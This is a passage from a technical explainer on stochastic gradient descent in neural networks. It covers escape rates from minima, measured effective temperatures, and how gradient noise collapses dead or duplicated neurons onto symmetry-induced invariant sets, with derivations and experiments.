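This is a power of the loss rather than an exponential. Mori and colleagues tested the prediction in a linear regression with one parameter and 100,000 examples. The fitted exponents agreed well with the predicted ones, except for a slight deviation at a learning rate of 1, where the continuous-time approximation is poor.

If the lowest loss is zero, p is infinite at the minimum. When there is only one sharp direction, the integral of p over any neighborhood of the minimum is also infinite, so no spread-out stationary distribution exists and SGD ends at the minimum itself. The landscape log L falls to −∞ as the loss approaches zero. For cross-entropy at small losses, Mori and colleagues measured noise proportional to L². The same rescaling of time then gives the landscape −1/L, which falls even faster.

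*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports a similar outcome in networks whose layers are all linear. It analyzes training in terms of modes, the components of the target that the network learns one after another. Without label noise, the long-run distribution of each mode is a single point, as in plain gradient descent. With label noise, each mode's distribution approximates a Boltzmann distribution for a finite time, though the researchers suspect that it also eventually shrinks to a point.

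For selection among solutions, this failure is more serious than the wrong shape, because minibatch noise alone cannot move SGD from the first exact fit it reaches to a more degenerate one.

### Escape from a minimum

SGD can still leave a minimum whose loss is positive. If the noise were isotropic and constant, the escape rate would be proportional to exp(−ΔL/T), where ΔL is the difference in loss between the minimum and the lowest saddle on the way out. Mori and colleagues find a rate that depends on the ratio of the two losses. Suppose that the Hessian at the minimum has k large eigenvalues, of typical size h, and that SGD moves only in those k directions. Then the escape rate is proportional to

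[L(saddle)/L(minimum)]^−(B/(ηh) + 1 − k/2).

With B/(ηh) = 10 and k = 10, the exponent is −6, so a saddle with twice the loss of the minimum reduces the rate by a factor of 64. If the loss at the minimum is zero, the rate is zero, as it must be without noise, whereas the exponential formula would give a positive rate.

A minimum is stable only if the exponent is negative, which requires

k < 2(B/(ηh) + 1).

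For B = 128, η = 0.1 and h = 10, the bound is 258 large eigenvalues. The escape formula is a limit for weak noise, where B/(ηh) is large compared with k, so it may not hold near the bound. For equal curvatures, though, the same bound follows without assuming weak noise. Far from a minimum of small positive loss, the density L^(−φ) falls off like r^(−2φ) with the distance r, while the volume of a thin shell grows like r^(k−1), so the total probability is finite only if 2φ exceeds k.

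To test the escape formula, Mori and colleagues trained a network with ten hidden neurons to tell even from odd digits until its loss settled near 0.035. They then changed the learning rate and batch size and measured how long the loss took to first exceed various multiples of that value. The average times followed a power law whose exponents matched the formula with h = 95.6, the largest Hessian eigenvalue, and k = 9. But they chose k = 9 to fit these results, and two separate estimates from the eigenvalues gave about 10 and 12.7, so the test supports the power law better than the dependence on k. The test also measured the time to cross a loss threshold rather than an actual barrier.

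The formula suggests a link to the learning coefficient λ, which equals k/2 when the loss is quadratic in k directions and exactly flat in the others. Replacing k/2 with λ at other minima is a heuristic that Mori and colleagues do not propose. With this substitution, the escape rate contains the factor [L(saddle)/L(minimum)]^λ, so a minimum with lower λ is more stable. Lowering λ by one divides the escape rate by L(saddle)/L(minimum), whereas it multiplies the minimum's posterior weight by about n. The two factors agree only if the loss at the minimum is about 1/n of the loss at the saddle.

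Curvature usually matters more than λ in this formula. In the example with B = 128, η = 0.1 and h = 10, raising h by 10 percent lowers B/(ηh) from 128 to about 116, which changes the exponent as much as adding 23 sharp directions would. Two minima with the same λ can therefore have very different escape rates, and rescaling the weights can change which rate is higher. The heuristic also assumes that noise has the same form near a highly degenerate minimum as near a quadratic one, which is generally false.

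### Temperatures measured in networks

One can also treat the temperature as a quantity to measure. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues, 2025) proposes that SGD with a fixed learning rate minimizes F = U − TS. Here U is the average training loss, S is the entropy of the distribution of weights, which measures how widely they spread, and T is the temperature, which should increase with the learning rate. The Gibbs distribution minimizes F. With T = 1/n and a flat prior, n times this minimum is the Bayesian free energy.

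They trained convolutional image classifiers with normalized weights at 28 learning rates between 0.00001 and 1, using batches of 128 and 1.6 million steps per run. They used a narrow network with 8 channels, which could not fit all the training images, and a wide one with 64 channels, which could. They estimated the entropy S from the distances between 1,000 successive weight vectors. For each learning rate, they then looked for the temperature T at which that learning rate gave the lowest U − TS. This amounts to setting T = dU/dS.

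In the narrow, underparameterized network, T was positive and rose steadily as the learning rate increased from 0.00018 to 0.01. The wide, overparameterized network behaved similarly at learning rates between 0.001 and 0.0052. But at low learning rates, its loss and entropy kept falling, and the temperature computed along the run decayed toward zero. The same contrast appeared in a second architecture and on a second dataset.

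Sadrtdinov and colleagues explain it by the gradients of single examples, which vanish at the optimum only if the network can fit every training example. It was not clear that the wide network could do so. As training progressed, its single-example gradients shrank like the full gradient to the power 0.78, where a power of 1 would mean exact proportionality. With fewer training images, the power rose toward 1.

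A well-behaved temperature of this kind does not show that the weights follow a Gibbs distribution. For example, take a quadratic minimum in d dimensions with Σ = cH. The excess loss is (ηc/4) tr H, and because every variance is ηc/2, the entropy is (d/2) log η plus a constant. Dividing the derivatives gives

T = dU/dS = ηc tr H/(2d).

This temperature is positive and rises with the learning rate, and U − TS has its minimum in the right place. SGD would pass the test perfectly, even though its variance in a flat direction could be fifty times too small. If c = 1/B, the temperature equals 1/n at the learning rate that Mandt, Hoffman and Blei found to be best.

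The calculation also shows that one temperature cannot describe the whole parameter space, because the measured temperature is proportional to the average curvature at the minimum. Minima with different average curvatures therefore have different temperatures, even at the same learning rate and batch size. In the running example, the temperature measured across the line x = 0 is 16 times higher at (0, 2) than at (0, 1). A Gibbs distribution over the whole parameter space requires the same T everywhere, and only then do free energies determine the relative probabilities of different regions.

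Mignacco and Urbani (2021), in *The effective noise of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use a stricter definition of temperature from physics. In equilibrium, a system's response to a small push is proportional to the rate at which its own fluctuations fade, and the proportionality factor gives the temperature. They computed both quantities for a one-layer classifier trained to separate two clouds of points, in the limit of many dimensions. When the classifier could not separate the clouds, the two quantities were proportional, so a temperature existed. When it could, the temperature fell to zero at the end of training.

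The temperature rose with the learning rate but was highest at intermediate batch sizes, whereas T ∝ η/B predicts that it falls steadily as the batch grows. This version of SGD sums the gradients in a batch instead of averaging them, and each example enters the batch with probability b. The variance of the sum is therefore proportional to b(1 − b), which is zero at b = 0 and b = 1, and this may explain the peak. A single temperature is also less surprising in this model than in a deep network, because the points are spread equally in all directions and the calculation averages over all weights.

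Before the temperature fell to zero, noise still affected which solution SGD would reach. Mignacco and Urbani studied separable problems using a variant of SGD in which examples stay in the batch for several steps. Noisier runs ended with fewer examples exactly at the required margin, which they interpret as a sign that these runs reached a wider part of the zero-loss region. This is a kind of preference for volume, but it arises on the way to the solution rather than from a Gibbs distribution over solutions.

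### A temperature for functions

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics*, apply the idea to the functions that a network computes. Let e be the network's error as a function of the input, and J the matrix that converts small changes in the parameters into changes in the output. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the error shrinks at rate M = JJᵀ, so it fades quickly along directions where M is large. With noise that is isotropic among functions, the part of the dynamics that depends only on e and M has the stationary distribution

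p(e) ∝ exp(−eᵀM⁻¹e/(2T)).

Strong label noise produces such noise, with T proportional to the learning rate and the variance of the label noise. A Gibbs distribution for the squared loss would instead have eᵀe in the exponent, without M⁻¹. The factor M⁻¹ follows from the equal-spread result, because parameters with equal variance in every direction produce errors with covariance proportional to JJᵀ, which is M.

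The remaining factor in the full distribution represents how many parameter settings produce each function. The paper derives from it a preference for learning fastest along directions that many parameter settings can realize. This preference grows with the noise and disappears without it, as expected of a volume-related effect. But the paper defines the factor as whatever the stationary distribution contains beyond p(e), so it weights parameter settings by how often training visits them, whereas Watanabe's volume weights them all equally. The theory also requires noise that is isotropic among functions, and minibatch noise on a finite training set is not.

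## Invariant sets and noise-driven collapse onto them

SGD can get trapped where gradient noise fades to zero, even at parameters that fit the data badly. Chen and colleagues base their theory of this effect on invariant sets, which SGD cannot leave at any learning rate or batch size. The whole parameter space is a trivial example, but more interesting ones arise because networks consist of interchangeable parts.

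### Dead and identical neurons

Take a hidden neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights v. Its output is φ(w·h + b), where h is the output of the previous layer and φ is the activation function. Suppose w, b and v are all zero and φ(0) = 0, which holds for ReLU, tanh and many other common activation functions. On any training example, the chain rule gives the following.

1. The gradient for each outgoing weight contains the neuron's output as a factor. That output is φ(0), which is zero.
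2. The gradients for the incoming weights and the bias contain a sum in which every term has an outgoing weight as a factor. All of these weights are zero, so the sum is zero.

When w, b and v are all zero, the gradient for each of the neuron's parameters is zero on every example, and therefore on every batch, so the neuron stays dead. If w and b are zero but v is not, the gradient for w is generally nonzero and the neuron can recover.

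Two neurons in the same layer stay identical during SGD if they start with equal incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights. They have the same output on every example, so their outgoing weights receive the same gradient. Because their outgoing weights are equal, a change in either neuron's output has the same effect on the loss, so their incoming weights and biases also receive the same gradient. Their shared parameters can keep changing, but each step changes both neurons by the same amount. Together they are equivalent to one neuron with doubled outgoing weights.

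A network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons has 1,536 invariant sets of the first kind, one per neuron, and 392,448 of the second, one per pair of neurons in the same layer. Residual connections, which add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one, make the conditions stricter because the neurons at both ends of the connection must be dead or identical.

### Reflection symmetries

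Both cases follow from a general theorem of Chen and colleagues. Let Q be a symmetric or orthogonal matrix such that replacing θ with Qθ leaves the loss on each example unchanged. Then the set A of parameters with Qθ = θ is invariant.

The proof starts by differentiating ℓ(Qθ) = ℓ(θ), which gives Qᵀ∇ℓ(Qθ) = ∇ℓ(θ). At a point of A, Qθ = θ, so Qᵀ∇ℓ(θ) = ∇ℓ(θ). If Q is symmetric, this is the same as Q∇ℓ(θ) = ∇ℓ(θ). If Q is orthogonal, multiplying both sides by Q gives the same equation. The gradient therefore lies in A, and since A is a linear subspace, a gradient step from a point in A stays in A.

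Q swaps the parameters of two identical neurons. For a dead neuron, it flips the signs of the incoming and outgoing weights and the bias. The sign flip leaves the output exactly unchanged only if φ is odd, like tanh. For other activation functions, Chen and colleagues need only an approximate symmetry, in which the change in loss shrinks faster than the distance to A.

Both matrices are reflections, and A is the mirror. Ziyin (2023), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, proves the result for exact reflections and adds that the Hessian at a point on the mirror has no cross terms between directions along it and directions across it. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) recovers both facts as a special case of a more general framework. Close to the mirror, each SGD step therefore multiplies the displacement x across it by a random matrix,

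x(t+1) ≈ (I − ηH_batch) x(t),

where H_batch is the batch's Hessian restricted to directions across the mirror. The noise in this step is proportional to x, so it fades as SGD approaches the mirror.

### Invariant sets, degenerate points and zero-loss sets

An invariant set need not contain a degenerate point or an exact fit. For each of these three kinds, the table gives one example that is neither of the other two. All the examples use squared error and SGD with a batch size of one.

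| Model and targets | Set | Invariant | Degenerate | Zero loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output θ², targets 1.1 and −0.9 | θ = 0 | yes | no | no |
| Output a + b, targets 1 and −1 | a + b = 0 | no | yes | no |
| Output a, target 0 with label noise | a = 0 | no | no | yes |

In the first row, the derivative of θ² is zero at θ = 0, so no example moves SGD from there, even though the average loss has a local maximum with nonzero curvature at that point. In the second row, the average loss is flat along the line a + b = 0, but each example moves SGD off the line. In the third row, the noiseless loss is ½a², and random errors in the target keep moving a.

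The notions can also coincide, as they do on the line y = 0 of the running example. Replacing y with −y leaves the output xy² unchanged, so the model itself is symmetric about this line, and the line stays invariant under label noise. Only the loss is symmetric about the line x = 0, because replacing x with −x flips the sign of the output, which leaves the loss unchanged only when the target is exactly 0. Label noise moves the target away from 0, so the line x = 0 stops being invariant.

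There is a more general connection at exact fit. Suppose that an exact fit lies on a mirror of the model's output, with k perpendicular directions across it. Reversing the displacement x across the mirror leaves the output unchanged, so the output has no term linear in x. If u is the displacement along the mirror, the residuals are at most of order |u| + |x|², and the loss is at most of order |u|² + |x|⁴. All k directions across the mirror therefore have zero curvature. With d parameters in total, the sum rule for learning coefficients gives

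λ ≤ (d − k)/2 + k/4 = d/2 − k/4.

An exact fit with two identical neurons of 100 parameters each thus has a λ at least 25 below d/2, the value at a nondegenerate minimum. This doesn't prove that merging the neurons lowers λ, since large networks are degenerate nearly everywhere and exact fits off the mirror may have an equally low λ. If collapse ends at a positive loss, the upper bound on λ no longer applies.

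### Why noise pulls inward

Suppose each step multiplies the distance from an invariant set by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average distance grows by 5 percent per step. But one step of each kind multiplies the distance by 0.9, so a typical run moves closer. If the distance starts at 1, then after 100 steps its average over runs is about 130, while its median is about 0.005. The average is large because a few runs end up very far away.

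*SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme example. The loss is quadratic with its maximum at 0, and the data are chosen so that each step either sends the parameter exactly to 0 or slightly more than doubles it, with equal probability. The average parameter grows exponentially, yet after 20 steps only about one run in a million is still away from the maximum. We therefore can't tell whether SGD escapes from the average distance or the average loss.

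The continuous-time version of such a process is geometric Brownian motion,

dθ = μθ dt + sθ dW,

where μ is the average growth rate and s is the strength of the noise. For small a, log(1 + a) is approximately a − a²/2. In a short time dt, the relative change a in θ has mean μ dt and mean square s² dt, so

d(log θ) = (μ − s²/2) dt + s dW.

The logarithm drifts at the constant rate μ − s²/2. If s² > 2μ, the drift is negative and θ tends to zero, even when μ is positive and θ would move away from zero without noise.

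Chen and colleagues call an invariant set stochastically attractive if runs that start close enough to it are as likely as one wants never to leave any chosen neighborhood. For geometric Brownian motion with s² > 2μ and μ ≥ 0, the probability of ever reaching a distance r from a starting distance θ₀ < r is

(θ₀/r)^(1 − 2μ/s²).

A run that starts at distance r/100 from the set reaches distance r with probability 0.1 if s² = 4μ and 0.66 if s² = 2.2μ, so attraction just above the threshold is weak. Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, prove a bound of the same power-law form for flat invariant sets in many dimensions. These results are local and give no estimate of how often a run comes near the set.

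### The condition in one dimension

Let {0} be an invariant set of SGD with a single parameter, and define the diffusion coefficient D = ηΣ/2, so that the noise term of the SDE is √(2D) dW. SGD cannot move from 0, so L′(0) = 0 and D(0) = 0. Because D is never negative, it has a minimum there and D′(0) = 0 as well. Close to 0, the SDE is then approximately

dθ = −L″(0)θ dt + √(D″(0)) θ dW.

This is geometric Brownian motion with μ = −L″(0) and s² = D″(0). Chen and colleagues prove that the set is attractive if

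L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0,

and not attractive if the left side is negative. If it is zero, higher derivatives decide. The first term is the curvature of the average loss. The second cannot be negative, so noise in one dimension only ever helps attraction. A negative curvature of −½D″(0) is the steepest local maximum that the noise can compensate for.

To see where the second term comes from, let hᵢ be the curvature of the loss on example i at 0. Near 0, the gradient on that example is hᵢθ, so the noise variance is Var(h)θ²/B and the condition becomes

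avg(h) + (η/2B) Var(h) > 0.

The pull comes from differences in curvature between examples, and it increases with η/B. If every example has the same curvature, minibatch noise has no effect. For a batch size of one, Ziyin finds nearly the same condition from the discrete steps, with the average of h² in place of the variance.

Weight decay, a penalty on the squared length of the weights, adds the same positive curvature in every direction and can make a set attractive without any noise. Ziyin proves that with enough weight decay, every minimum lies on the mirror. So dead or duplicated neurons in a network trained with weight decay are not by themselves evidence that noise caused the collapse.

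In the running example, the average loss has zero curvature across the line y = 0, so any amount of label noise makes the line attractive at points away from the origin. Near (x₀, 0), one step multiplies y by about 1 + 2ηx₀ε, where ε is the average label error in the batch. The logarithm of |y| falls by an average of 2η²σ²x₀²/B per step. With σ = 0.1, η = 0.01, batches of one and x₀ = 1, noise alone halves a typical distance from the line in about 350,000 steps. The average gradient also pulls y toward zero, more strongly than the noise does until |y| falls to about 0.01.

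In this case, label noise holds SGD near the line with λ = 1/4 and pushes it off the line with λ = 1/2, which agrees with the ranking by λ. But the pull is proportional to x₀², while λ is constant along the line.

### The condition in many dimensions

Most invariant sets in a network have many directions that lead away from them. In the small transformer that Ramachandran and Sra study, for example, two hidden neurons can differ in 257 parameters. Noise in these directions does not always pull the parameters toward the set.

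Suppose SGD is at a distance r from the set. As explained above, a random step of size a straight toward or away from the set lowers the average logarithm of the distance by about a²/(2r²). A step of the same size perpendicular to the line connecting SGD to the set increases the distance from r to √(r² + a²), which raises the logarithm by about a²/(2r²). With equal noise in k directions across the set, one direction lowers the average logarithm and k − 1 raise it, for a total change of about (k − 2)a²/(2r²). The effects cancel for k = 2, and for k ≥ 3 the noise drives SGD away. Ramachandran and Sra likewise conclude that equal noise in several directions cannot trap SGD by itself.

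The sufficient condition of Chen and colleagues takes both effects into account. Let D be the matrix ηΣ/2, and let D⊥ be the part of it that acts across the set. For some δ > 0, at every point of the set and for every unit vector n perpendicular to it, the second derivative along n of

L − ½ tr D⊥ + (1 − δ) nᵀDn

must be positive. Three terms compete here.

- L contributes the curvature of the average loss. Positive curvature pulls SGD inward.
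- The term −½ tr D⊥ contains the noise in all directions across the set and counts against attraction.
- The term nᵀDn is the noise along n itself. It counts in favor of attraction, at nearly twice the weight it has in the trace.

When there is only one direction across the set, the two noise terms combine to nearly +½D, as in the one-dimensional condition. Separately, the second derivative of nᵀDn along n must exceed δ, so there must be some noise toward and away from the set in every direction.

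The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because SGD does not stay on one side of the set. Its displacement from the set rotates, and a strong pull in some directions can offset a push in others. Collapse depends on the Lyapunov exponent, the long-run average growth rate of the log distance to the set. Ziyin uses the exponent's sign as the criterion for collapse, but the exponent has no simple formula for general random matrices. In real networks, collapse therefore depends on whether the noise is concentrated in a few directions, and the number of interchangeable neurons alone does not determine it.

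### The double well

The model with output θ² can be solved exactly. Let the targets have mean μ > 0 and variance V, and let the loss on each example be ¼(θ² − y)². Apart from a constant, the average loss is

L(θ) = ¼(θ² − μ)²,

with minima at θ = ±√μ and a local maximum at θ = 0. The batch gradient is θ³ − θȳ, where ȳ is the average target in the batch. The SDE is therefore

dθ = (μθ − θ³) dt + sθ dW, with s² = ηV/B.

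Chen and colleagues study this equation directly. A run that starts at a positive θ stays positive. In the stationary density p(θ), the flows due to drift and noise cancel, so

(μθ − θ³)p = ½ d(s²θ²p)/dθ.

Write q for s²θ²p. Dividing by q gives

d(log q)/dθ = 2μ/(s²θ) − 2θ/s²,

so q is proportional to θ^(2μ/s²) exp(−θ²/s²). Dividing q by θ² gives the density,

p(θ) ∝ θ^(2μ/s² − 2) exp(−θ²/s²).

The formula Chen and colleagues print has an extra factor of 2/s² in the exponent of θ. This appears to be a misplaced constant, since the printed formula does not generally give the threshold they state. The version above agrees with Ramachandran and Sra, who find that θ² has a Gamma distribution with shape μ/s² − ½ and scale s².

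The integral of a power of θ near zero is finite only if the exponent exceeds −1, which here means s² < 2μ. In that range, the average of θ² is μ − s²/2, which falls steadily to zero as s² rises to 2μ. The table shows the case μ = 1.

| s² | Exponent of θ | Density near θ = 0 | Long-run share of time with θ < 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | goes to zero | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0 | finite | 11% |
| 1.5 | −0.67 | infinite, but with a finite integral | 47% |
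| 2 or more | −1 or less | infinite, with an infinite integral | 100% |

When s² ≥ 2μ, the distribution collapses to the point θ = 0, the local maximum of the average loss. No effective temperature can reproduce this, because a density proportional to exp(−L/T) is lower at the maximum than at the minima, however large T is.

For example, the two targets 1.1 and −0.9 have mean μ = 0.1 and variance V = 1, so with batches of one the predicted threshold is a learning rate of 0.2. At η = 0.3, a step near zero multiplies θ by 1.33 or 0.73. The product of these factors is 0.97, and runs collapse to zero. At η = 0.1, the factors are 1.11 and 0.91, their product is 1.01, and runs move away from zero.

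The collapse at η = 0.3 raises the average loss by only μ²/4 = 0.0025, but with 10,000 examples this makes the posterior density at θ = 0 lower than at the minima by a factor of e²⁵, about 70 billion. The factor grows with the number of examples, whereas the threshold for collapse depends on the examples only through the mean and variance of their targets. Collapse therefore does not follow the Bayesian tradeoff between degeneracy and loss, and the attracting point in this case is not degenerate.

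### A single neuron

Chen and colleagues also work out when a neuron with one input and one output dies. Its output is w₂φ(w₁x), with φ(0) = 0, and training uses squared loss with label noise. Let β be the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin,

β = Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ².

The point w₁ = w₂ = 0 is stochastically attractive if

ησ²|φ′(0)|/(2B) > |β|.

The left side measures the noise and the right side the signal in the data. Chen and colleagues write the noise as a single amplitude ζ, whose square corresponds to σ²/B here. They scale it so that it doesn't weaken as the dataset grows, whereas it would if every step averaged fresh label errors over all n examples. For tanh, with η = 0.1, σ = 1 and batches of one, the threshold is a slope of 0.05. A neuron that starts close enough to zero will probably never learn a weaker relationship, even though learning it would lower the average loss.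 With batches of ten, the threshold falls to 0.005.

The proof uses the sum and the difference of the two weights. Let M be the average of xᵢ² and suppose, for simplicity, that φ′(0) = 1. Near the origin, the neuron's output is about w₁w₂x, and the SDE becomes

dw₁ = βM w₂ dt + s w₂ dW,
dw₂ = βM w₁ dt + s w₁ dW,

with s² = ησ²M/B and the same noise dW in both equations. Adding them gives geometric Brownian motion for w₁ + w₂, with growth rate βM. Subtracting them gives it for w₁ − w₂, with growth rate −βM. Both quantities tend to zero if s² > 2|β|M, which is the condition above.

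The sufficient condition for many dimensions does not apply directly to this neuron. Where w₂ = 0 and w₁ ≠ 0, the noise moves only w₂, so it is perpendicular to the neuron's displacement. The neuron still collapses because its displacement does not stay on the w₁ axis.

If β is zero, there is no signal to learn, and any amount of label noise makes the origin attractive. For a neuron with φ(z) = z, the average loss is then ½M w₁²w₂² plus a constant, which has the same form as the earlier example x²y². All exact fits have the same λ, but the origin has the larger multiplicity and therefore the lower free energy, so the noise and the free energy favor the same point. If β is small but nonzero, the signal is weak and the origin is a nondegenerate saddle. Collapse still favors the origin, so label noise can oppose the free energy in this case.

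### Curved sets, ReLU and other gaps

The theorems on attraction cover only flat invariant sets. Ramachandran and Sra note that on a curved set, noise causes an additional drift that depends on the curvature and couples motion across the set to motion along it. Chen and colleagues leave this case open.

Two ReLU neurons can become redundant without becoming equal, so a test that checks only for equal weights would miss such pairs. Suppose that one neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all c times those of another neuron in the same layer, for some c > 0. Its output is c times as large, and by the chain rule so are all its gradients. Every SGD step therefore preserves the ratio, so there is a flat invariant set for each value of c, with identical neurons as the case c = 1. The union of these sets over all c is also invariant, but it is curved. Chen and colleagues replaced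 ReLU with GELU, a smooth alternative, in their experiments on deep networks because of ReLU's additional symmetry.

A ReLU neuron can also die with nonzero weights. If its preactivation is negative on every training example, its output and all its gradients are zero. A neuron in the first hidden layer then stays dead, because its inputs are fixed data. The parameters for which this happens fill a region with positive volume. SGD can enter that region in a single large step, and noise that fades near a mirror plays no role.

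Real losses may also have symmetries that are continuous or only approximate. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) considers a loss with a continuous symmetry plus a small term that breaks it. SGD still tends toward a point determined by its noise, but the extra term shifts that point in proportion to the term's size. With a reflection symmetry, a similar term would generally add a gradient perpendicular to the mirror, so the mirror would no longer be exactly invariant.

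The continuous-time equations are an approximation. For a single direction, the exact discrete-step condition for collapse is that the average of log|1 − ηh| is negative, where h is the curvature on the batch. The original proof that flat invariant sets of SGD remain invariant under the SDE also has a technical gap, because it assumes that the square root of D varies smoothly enough, which can fail exactly where the noise vanishes. Ramachandran and Sra close the gap by building the noise term from the gradients of individual examples instead of the matrix square root.

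Most large networks train with Adam, which rescales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients. Two nearly identical neurons may have different gradient histories and therefore different step sizes. Ramachandran and Sra show that the average pull can then lead to a point slightly off the invariant set, so the neurons end up close together without fully merging. Their trapping result for Adam also depends on the step-size factors staying nearly constant while the neurons converge.

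## Dead and duplicated neurons in trained networks

The theory of attraction doesn't establish whether training from a random start ever comes close to an invariant set. Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in two standard image classifiers, both with GELU activations. They trained VGG-16, a plain convolutional network, on the 10 classes of the CIFAR-10 dataset, and ResNet-18, which has residual connections, on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

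### Counting independent neurons

In a convolutional layer, a neuron is a channel, and its parameters are the filter weights that lead into and out of it. For two neurons in the same layer with weight vectors w and w′, Chen and colleagues define the distance

dist = 2‖w − w′‖² / (‖w‖² + ‖w′‖²).

The distance between two neurons is 0 if their weight vectors are identical and 2 if they are perpendicular. Unrelated neurons nearly always have a distance close to 2, because random vectors with thousands of entries are almost perpendicular, and a neuron in the later layers of VGG-16 has 4,608 incoming weights.

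The researchers first removed dead neurons, those whose incoming and outgoing weights had norms below 10 percent of the largest in the layer. They then grouped the remaining neurons by the distance between their combined incoming and outgoing weights. The fraction of independent neurons is the number of groups divided by the total number of neurons. A low fraction can therefore mean many dead neurons, many duplicates, or both.

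The paper describes the cutoff for identical neurons in two ways. The main text requires a difference of less than 10 percent of the neurons' norms, which means dist < 0.01 for vectors of equal length. The appendix uses dist < 0.1, which allows a difference of up to 32 percent. Both cutoffs are far below the dist of 2 expected for unrelated neurons.

After 100,000 steps for VGG-16 and a million for ResNet-18, several layers contained large groups of nearly identical neurons. The researchers sorted the neurons by their incoming weights alone, and the outgoing weights showed the same groups. Both sets of weights must match for SGD to be near the invariant set. Two neurons that detect the same feature could still have different outgoing weights. Ganguli, in *Stochastic collapse AND (explainable AI/neuro OR beating power laws)* (2023), a talk on these experiments, adds that the biases match too.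 In the collapsed layers, the distribution of distances between neurons developed a peak near 0 during training, so the neurons moved closer together.

The early layers of VGG-16 did not collapse. The fraction of independent neurons dropped sharply between the seventh and eighth convolutional layers, where the number of channels doubles from 256 to 512. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that collapse removes excess capacity. In ResNet-18 the fraction rose and fell from layer to layer, which they attribute to the stricter conditions that residual connections impose.

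### Learning rate, label noise and batch size

Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons after 100,000 steps in both networks. More label noise had the same effect. In the label-noise experiment, the researchers gave a fixed percentage of the images in each batch a random wrong label and trained for a million steps at a constant learning rate.

With the learning rate fixed at 0.02, changing the batch size shifted the fraction of independent neurons irregularly. This does not match the continuous-time theory, in which the strength of minibatch noise depends on η/B, so halving the batch should act like doubling the learning rate. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the cause is sampling without replacement, together with the random transformations they applied to the images. The transformations alone would not explain it, because their noise also averages out in proportion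 to 1/B.

Too much noise might also weaken collapse. In a small simulation with two neurons and label noise, Chen and colleagues found that the neurons merged faster as the learning rate or the noise increased, but only up to a threshold. Beyond a certain learning rate, they no longer merged. If large networks behave similarly, a smaller batch could increase collapse in some layers and reduce it in others. But then it is unclear why the learning rate had a fairly regular effect.

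### A linear teacher and student

Chen and colleagues use a model with two linear networks, a teacher and a student, to explain why collapse might improve generalization. The teacher is a low-rank matrix, and the training targets are its outputs on random inputs plus random errors. The student has two layers, with output M₂M₁x, and is large enough to represent any matrix. A matrix is a sum of modes, each of which maps one input pattern to one output pattern with a strength called its singular value. Let s be a mode's singular value in the matrix of correlations between the training inputs and targets.

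Four assumptions separate the modes from one another.

- The inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
- Label noise acts on each mode independently, with amplitude ζ.
- The student's modes are aligned with those of the data from the start.
- Each mode starts with equal strength in the student's two layers.

The noise enforces the last condition by itself, since the difference between the squared strengths in the two layers shrinks like exp(−ηζ²t).

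If w is the strength of a mode in each layer, its strength in the student as a whole is w², and

dw = (sw − w³) dt + √(ηζ²) w dW.

This is the double-well equation of the previous section, with s in place of μ and ηζ² as the squared strength of the noise. SGD therefore never learns a mode with s < ηζ²/2. It learns stronger modes, each to an average strength of s − ηζ²/2. Without noise, gradient descent eventually learns every mode, strong ones first, so it can leave out weak modes only by stopping early.

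Leaving out the weak modes helps because they consist mostly of errors in the targets. Suppose the teacher is a large square matrix and the errors alone would produce modes with strengths between 0 and 2. According to the random matrix theory that Chen and colleagues use, a teacher mode of strength 2 appears in the data with strength 2.5, while teacher modes weaker than 1 cannot be distinguished from the errors. A threshold of 2.2 would suppress every mode that comes from errors and keep the teacher mode of strength 2, although the student would learn it with an average strength of only 0.3.

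Lowering the learning rate then lets the student learn the remaining modes more fully. It also lowers the threshold, so some suppressed modes can grow again, but they start from very small values. While w² is small, its logarithm changes at an average rate of 2s − ηζ². With ζ = 1, dropping η from 0.1 to 0.01 after 10,000 training steps lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. The table shows two modes with s between these values.

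| Strength s in the data | Average change in log w² before the drop | Steps needed after the drop to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | −20 | about 29,000 |
| 0.02 | −60 | 200,000 |

Individual runs vary widely around these averages. If training continues for another 50,000 steps, a typical run recovers only the stronger mode. Holding the high learning rate for twice as long doubles both recovery times, so fewer weak modes recover before training ends.

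In simulations with a rank-8 teacher, 64 inputs and outputs, and 1,024 training examples, students trained with more label noise had lower test error. Without label noise, smaller batches also lowered test error. Batch size had the expected effect in the linear model, unlike in the deep networks.

### Holding the learning rate high

People often keep the learning rate high long after the training loss has stopped falling, because the network generalizes better after they eventually lower it. If the model applies, this may help because weak modes are still shrinking while the loss is flat.

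Chen and colleagues tested this in VGG-16 and ResNet-18. They held the learning rate at 0.1 for 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps, then lowered it to 0.01. Training loss and test accuracy had already leveled off by 10,000 steps, but networks kept at the higher rate for longer had fewer independent neurons just before the drop and reached higher final accuracy. The results are averages over eight runs.

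The experiment varied the length of the first phase but did not control the amount of collapse directly. A longer phase at a high learning rate could change many other properties of the network, any of which might improve accuracy. To show that collapse is responsible, one would have to prevent the neurons from merging during that phase, or merge them artificially at its start, and compare the final accuracy. Ganguli calls the correlation "the only experimental statement I can tell you" and describes the explanation for nonlinear networks as just a story.

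### Weight decay as a rival explanation

Chen and colleagues trained all their deep networks with weight decay of 0.0005 and momentum of 0.9, according to the appendix of their 2023 paper, and they report no run without weight decay. This is a serious gap because weight decay can make a set attractive even without gradient noise.

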